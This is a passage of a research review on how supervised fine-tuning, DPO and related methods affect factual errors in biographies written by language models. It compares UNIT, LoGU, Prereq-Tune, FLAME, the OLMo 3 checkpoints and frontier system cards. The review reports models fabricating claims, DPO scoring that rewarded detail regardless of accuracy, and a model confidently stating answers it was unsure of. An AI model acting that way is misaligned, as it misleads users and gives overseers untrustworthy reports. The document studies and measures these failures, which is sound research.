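Deleting claims makes answers less informative. With UNIT, Wu and colleagues keep the human answers intact and list the uncertain claims in a "reflection" section at the end. If there are more than ten, they replace the list with a warning that most of the answer may be wrong. If there are none, they use the section to express confidence in the whole answer.

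This makes a useful comparison with UNIT-cut, because both methods use the same measure and the same threshold. After training on all of LFRQA, the collection of human-written answers in Wu and colleagues' main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B produced these results on Bios:

| What happened to the uncertain claims in training | Share of true claims |
|---|---|
| Left as they were | 50.2% |
| Listed in a reflection section | 49.8% |
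| Removed | 70.5% |

Listing the doubtful claims did not stop the model from making similar claims in the main answer. Across all their training sets, Wu and colleagues found no significant effect on truthfulness or helpfulness. This fits the view that training the model to state unfamiliar facts causes the harm, although removing the claims also made the training answers shorter.

The reflection section could still help readers if it identified the false claims. Wu and colleagues measure this with an honesty score, which averages the share of false claims the section lists and the share of true claims it leaves out. Random listing would score 50%. Their models scored 51–55% on Bios and 50–54% on WildHalu.

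Suppose a biography has 10 true and 10 false claims, and the reflection lists 4 of the false ones and 3 of the true ones. The score is the average of the 40% of false claims listed and the 70% of true claims left out, or 55%. Ignoring every listed claim would leave 7 true and 6 false, which lowers the error rate from 50% to 46%.

The models did learn part of the task. When the training data included LFRQA, they scored 59–71% on Bios at listing the claims that claim-conditioned probability marked as uncertain. But claim-conditioned probability only weakly predicts whether a claim is true, so a list based on it can't be much more accurate.

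### Replacing a false detail with a stated doubt

In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replace false claims within the answer with expressions of uncertainty. For example, "She was born on August 15, 1974" becomes "I am not sure when she was born." This removes the detail, which UNIT preserves. They started from the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so their results concern further training of finished assistants rather than the first fine-tuning of a base model.

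Each chat model first writes an answer, and GPT-4o checks the claims in it. The training answer keeps the true claims, turns some of the false ones into expressions of doubt, and leaves out the rest. Doubts can make up at most a fifth of its statements. An answer with 8 true and 12 false claims becomes one with 8 true claims and 2 doubts, so the method deletes most of the false claims in inaccurate biographies.

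After SFT on these answers, Yang and colleagues apply DPO to train the model to prefer the edited answer to its original one, and the original to a deliberately bad version that expresses doubt about true claims and states false ones confidently. The table shows the average numbers per biography for Mistral.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Stated doubts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
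| Original chat model | 17.7 | 27.9 | not counted | 61% |
| SFT | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 46% |
| SFT and DPO | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 35% |

The final model made 21.4 fewer false claims per biography and stated 6.3 doubts, so it left out most of those false claims without stating a doubt in their place. The number of true claims fell too. Llama 3's error rate dropped from 48% to 29% and its false claims from 20.4 to 4.8, but its true claims dropped from about 22 to about 12. Yang and colleagues do not report how often either model refused outright.

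Most of the trained Mistral model's doubts on Bios were justified, since it failed to answer 81% of them when Yang and colleagues turned them into direct questions. The original model reached 77% when asked to express uncertainty, but it made 22.3 false claims per biography. Training therefore had little effect on how well the model chose what to doubt on this test, and a much larger effect on how many false claims it made. On LongFact, which covers 38 topics, only 55% of the trained model's doubts were justified.

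The doubts in the answers also became more specific after training. With a prompt alone, answers often included broad statements of uncertainty about someone's early life, which do not warn the reader about a particular false date. After training, the doubts were more often about dates. Human raters found answers most helpful when training aimed for 20% doubts, and less helpful and less fluent at 60%.

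In a side experiment directly relevant to familiarity, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on edited answers from Mistral instead of its own. Both training sets consisted of claims that had passed the same check, plus expressions of doubt, so they should have been about equally accurate. Llama 3's error rate on Bios was 48% before any extra training. SFT lowered it to 42% with Llama 3's own answers but raised it to 53% with Mistral's.

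Unfamiliar facts would be expected to have this effect, although the two models' answers may also differ in style. The gap was only 1 to 2 points on the other two test sets, and it shrank to 2 points on Bios after DPO. Yang and colleagues updated only parts of the attention layers, which should limit damage to stored facts, so imitation is a more likely cause of the gap than interference.

### Teaching the facts before the biographies

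The methods above change the training answers to fit what the model has already learned. Liu and colleagues instead train the model on the facts before training it to write the biographies. Their method, Prereq-Tune, stores facts and writing skill in separate modules, each a small set of adjustments to the model's parameters.

In the first stage, the knowledge module learns the facts in the training biographies from many paraphrases of each one. In the second, Liu and colleagues freeze this module and train a skill module on the biographies themselves. They then discard the knowledge module and use only the skill module for new requests:

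- second stage of training: base model + knowledge module + skill module
- use: base model + skill module

The model has already learned the facts in a biography before the skill module is trained to write it. The module doesn't need to memorise those facts or guess, so it can learn to use whatever knowledge is stored in the model.

This makes it possible to train on invented people, whose facts are certain to be unfamiliar to the base model. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to create 397 invented people and made five versions of the knowledge module for each, with a random selection of the person's facts in each version. The biography paired with each version mentions only the facts in that version. If one version contains Avery Linwood's birth year and another contains the birthplace, the skill module must learn to mention whichever fact is in the knowledge module.

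They tested Llama 3 8B on the 183 people from Min and colleagues' study and removed generic and subjective claims before scoring. The last two columns of the table are products of averages and omit the covariance term.

| Training biographies | Claims per biography | Error rate | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people, Wikipedia text | 20.8 | 67.3% | 14.0 | 6.8 |
| Only the more popular real people | 15.4 | 58.8% | 9.1 | 6.3 |
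| Invented people, ordinary SFT | 20.6 | 84.6% | 17.4 | 3.2 |
| Invented people, facts taught first | 16.0 | 54.7% | 8.8 | 7.2 |

Ordinary SFT on biographies of invented people gave an error rate 17 points higher than SFT on biographies of real people, with almost the same number of claims. This is some of the clearest evidence that unfamiliar training biographies can raise the error rate and not only make answers longer. GPT-4's writing style is unlikely to explain the increase, because training on GPT-4 paraphrases of the real biographies gave an error rate of 65.3%.

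Teaching the facts first lowered the error rate for invented people by 30 points. The biographies became shorter but contained more than twice as many true claims. In a separate comparison at similar lengths, Prereq-Tune was more accurate than both ordinary SFT on real people and training only on popular people. Removing the less popular people from the training set, a much simpler remedy, lowered the error rate by 8.5 points.

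When Liu and colleagues used Prereq-Tune with biographies of real people, the error rate was 54.4%, almost the same as with invented people. The familiarity of the training biographies therefore changed the error rate by 17 points in ordinary SFT, but hardly at all when the model had learned the facts beforehand.

The size of the 17-point difference is less certain than its direction. Liu and colleagues trained the ordinary SFT model on invented people with the settings that worked best for Prereq-Tune, but tuned the settings for real people separately. This control may therefore have had too much training. It was also trained on five different biographies of each invented person, with no indication of which facts to include, and this could have taught it to choose details arbitrarily. Liu and colleagues do not report refusals.

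The control also memorised new facts from the invented biographies. It could reproduce 33% of their names, places and other named items, compared with 11% for the Prereq-Tune model and 10% for a model that had never seen the biographies. Interference from these new facts could explain some of the damage. Like self-distillation, Prereq-Tune may help partly by protecting what the model already knows.

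Ordinary SFT on invented biographies seems to have damaged more than the model's guesses about obscure people. Accuracy fell from 16.8% to 8.7%, or 8 points, for the less familiar people in the test. The average fall over everyone was 17 points, so accuracy must have fallen by more than 17 points for the better-known people. The model may have lost facts it knew, as interference predicts, or it may have started to guess about familiar people too, as Dang and colleagues' short-answer results also suggested.

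## Observations of general-purpose models across training stages

Developers often train general assistants on broad collections of requests and answers without checking which claims the base model already knows. In the cases with the most detailed results, models wrote biographies in which more than half of the claims were false after SFT on such data. Later training increased the number of false claims in one case and cut it by more than half in another. Each stage changes many things at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of unfamiliar claims on fabrication.

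### Llama 2 70B, from base model to chat model

After their pilot on biographies, Lin and colleagues tested FLAME on general instructions with Llama 2 70B, now several generations old. They trained one copy on 3,200 Open Assistant prompts with human answers. They trained another on the same prompts, but for the 1,013 that called for facts, they used answers written by the base model instead.

Lin and colleagues then trained both copies with DPO on about 18,000 pairs of the models' own answers. The SFT models had scored these answers for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. For the full FLAME method, they added about 4,200 pairs ranked by factual accuracy. The table shows the average number of claims in biographies of the 183 people from the pilot.

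| Model | True claims | False claims | All claims | Pooled error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with sample biographies in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 28.8 | 47% |
| SFT on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 47.9 | 56% |
| SFT with self-written factual answers | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.4 | 49% |
| SFT on human answers, then ordinary DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 59% |
| Full FLAME method | 25.9 | 28.5 | 54.4 | 52% |
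| Llama 2 Chat, Meta's own chat model | 23.4 | 43.6 | 67.0 | 65% |

SFT on human answers added 19.1 claims per biography, and 13.3 of them (about 70%) were false. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the rise in false claims comes from the larger number of claims and the rest from the higher error rate.

The human answers probably contained facts the base model did not know, but length alone could also raise the error rate, since claims later in a biography tend to be less accurate. The length of the base model's output also depended on the sample biographies in its prompt, which the fine-tuned models did not receive. Longer samples might have led the base model to write longer and less accurate biographies without any fine-tuning.

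The model trained on self-written factual answers is a better comparison, because it had the same prompts and also went through SFT. The model trained on human answers made 8.5 more claims per biography, 7.3 of them false. If 70% of any extra claims are false, length would account for about 6 of those 7.3. But under the imitation theory, unfamiliar answers can train a model to supply details it hasn't learned. The extra length would then be part of the harm from unfamiliar claims, and adjusting for it would understate that harm.

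False claims can increase without new human-written answers. Ordinary DPO used pairs of answers that the model itself had written, yet it added 11.7 claims per biography, again about 70% of them false. On general requests, an automatic judge preferred the resulting model's answers to the SFT model's in 73% of comparisons. The scoring seems to have favoured detail whether or not the model could supply it accurately.

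The extra detail was more accurate on subjects other than biographies. On 141 knowledge-intensive prompts from several sources, ordinary DPO added 6.9 true claims and 1.0 false claims per answer. On 241 factual requests from a general instruction test, it added 6.2 true claims and 5.6 false ones. The biography test includes many obscure people, which may be why the same training did more harm there.

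Two of Lin and colleagues' examples fit this explanation. After ordinary DPO, the model wrote a detailed but error-filled biography of the little-known Marianne McAndrew, while the full FLAME model wrote a shorter one. For the better-known Ji Sung, both models gave detailed and mostly correct answers.

The full FLAME method produced 6.5 fewer false claims and 1.3 more true ones per biography than the ordinary pipeline, with no loss in rated helpfulness. The full method changes both the SFT answers and the preference pairs. With self-written factual answers in SFT followed by ordinary DPO, the model made 28.7 false claims per biography, nearly the same as with the full method, so the SFT answers account for most of the difference in false claims. Lin and colleagues do not report refusals for any of these models.

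Llama 2 Chat made more than three times as many false claims as the base model prompted with sample biographies, but only about one and a half times as many true ones. Meta used proprietary training data, so the reason is unclear.

### OLMo 3 after each stage

The developers of OLMo 3 7B released checkpoints of the model after SFT, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which automatic checks score the answers. Becker and colleagues tested all three on the 500 people in Bios. Refusals rose from 9 after SFT to 200 after DPO and 229 after reinforcement learning. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7% and then 51.8%. The table gives the same calculation for these checkpoints as for their other models.

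| OLMo 3 checkpoint | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Error rate | False claims per prompt | True claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 98.2% | 30.8 | 69.3% | 20.9 | 9.3 |
| After DPO | 60.0% | 38.1 | 54.3% | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 54.2% | 34.6 | 48.2% | 9.0 | 9.7 |

The two later stages reduced false claims per prompt by 57% without reducing the number of true ones. Refusals contributed more to this drop than the lower error rate did. The biographies became slightly longer, which on its own would have added false claims.

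The people the final checkpoint refused to describe were probably mostly obscure, so part of the fall in its error rate comes from selection. Suppose it described 271 of the 491 people whom the SFT checkpoint described, and that the SFT checkpoint's biographies were all equally long. For selection to explain the whole fall, 95% of the SFT checkpoint's claims about the other 220 people would have to be false. That is possible but high, given that the equivalent figure was about 78% for people whom only one of Becker and colleagues' Qwen models described. The later training stages therefore probably also made the biographies that OLMo still wrote more accurate.

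The model did not improve similarly on WildHalu. Its error rate was 22.1% after SFT, 23.4% after DPO and 21.5% after reinforcement learning, while refusals rose only from 7 to 29 out of 500. False claims per prompt went from 3.9 after SFT to 4.0 after reinforcement learning. The later training mainly helped with subjects the model knew little about, where refusing prevents the most errors.

DPO increased false claims in Lin and colleagues' ordinary pipeline but reduced them here, so its effect depends on which answers it rewards. OLMo's three checkpoints at least share a base model, and each later stage starts from the one before, but each stage brings new prompts and answers and a different training objective. Becker and colleagues did not measure how many claims at any stage were unfamiliar to the base model.

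### Larger training sets and a finished chat model

Becker and colleagues' results on Bios do not settle whether a larger SFT dataset does more harm, because it contains more unfamiliar facts, or less, because it gives the model more practice. They compared models trained on their small Open Assistant set with models trained on two much larger collections, Tülu 3 and OLMo's official data, Dolci. They also tested Qwen 3 Instruct, Alibaba's own chat model, at the same size as their Qwen models.

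| Model and training | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | Error rate | False claims per prompt | True claims per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B, SFT on Open Assistant | 99.2% | 28.3 | 64.0% | 18.0 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, SFT on Tülu 3 | 99.8% | 15.7 | 65.6% | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3 Instruct | 51.4% | 39.2 | 39.5% | 8.0 | 12.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B, SFT on Open Assistant | 99.4% | 28.8 | 62.7% | 18.0 | 10.7 |
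| OLMo 3 7B, SFT on Dolci | 98.2% | 30.8 | 69.3% | 20.9 | 9.3 |

Training on Tülu 3 almost halved the number of false claims per prompt, but only because the biographies were shorter. True claims also fell by nearly half, and the error rate was about the same as with Open Assistant. The OLMo model had a higher error rate and made slightly more claims when trained on Dolci than when trained on Open Assistant. The models did not learn from either large collection to refuse requests about people they knew little about.

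Qwen 3 Instruct refused nearly as many prompts as the Recall Rewrite model did, but it made more than twice as many claims in the biographies it wrote, with a slightly lower error rate. A model can therefore refuse often and still write detailed biographies. Alibaba has not released the SFT data or the intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers cannot tell which stage produced this behaviour or whether Alibaba controlled the familiarity of the answers. Becker and colleagues add that the model may have seen the test material during training.

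To measure the effect of unfamiliar claims in a general-purpose model, researchers would have to remove them from its SFT data, repeat the later training stages and compare the result with the original model. Becker and colleagues did not test whether the benefits of Recall Rewrite survive further training. Their method cost $44 in fees for outside models to process 3,468 examples. At that rate, a million examples would cost about $12,700. These figures exclude the computing needed to question the base model and train the comparison models.

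### Biographies by frontier models

Tests of leading commercial models show how much they still fabricate, but not why, because their developers disclose little about the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test in which models wrote biographies without web browsing. To grade them, o3 listed the claims in each answer and used the web to mark each claim true, false or unsure. The table compares these results with those on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its last column gives the share left after subtracting right and wrong answers.

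| Model | Error rate in biographies | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 3.7% | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 3.7% | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | 7.8% | 11% | 31% | 58% |
| GPT-5 main | 6.9% | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 24% | 75% | 1% |

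Differences in knowledge do not explain these error rates. GPT-5 thinking and o3 answered almost the same share of short questions correctly, but o3's error rate in biographies was more than six times as high. The mini version of GPT-5 thinking got far fewer short questions right than the full version, yet their biographies had the same error rate. The smaller model may have written less, or refused more often as it did on SimpleQA. OpenAI does not report refusals or claim counts for the biographies, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

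The error rates also cannot be compared directly with those for Qwen and OLMo, because OpenAI's checker searched the web instead of relying on each person's Wikipedia page. Amatya and colleagues found that this choice can change precision by about 20 points. OpenAI reported that with browsing enabled during the test, the error rate in biographies fell to 1.0% for GPT-5 thinking and 5.7% for o3.

OpenAI reports the number of correct claims for ordinary ChatGPT conversations with browsing. GPT-5 thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, with 4.5% of all its claims wrong, while o3 averaged 7.7, with 12.7% wrong. That is about 0.3 and 1.1 false claims per response, so shorter answers explain little of the improvement. But a model that can look facts up may behave differently when it has to rely on memory.

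OpenAI's system cards from July to September 2026 report other tests of factual accuracy. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 in conversations where users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that a newer version of Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on each of three sets of difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, again in conversations that users had flagged.

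The Astra test counts how many responses contain at least one error, which depends heavily on response length. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, 18% of answers with 10 claims and 45% of answers with 30 claims will contain an error. A model could therefore improve its score by writing shorter answers with the same error rate. The card does not give the number of claims per response. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

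Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.
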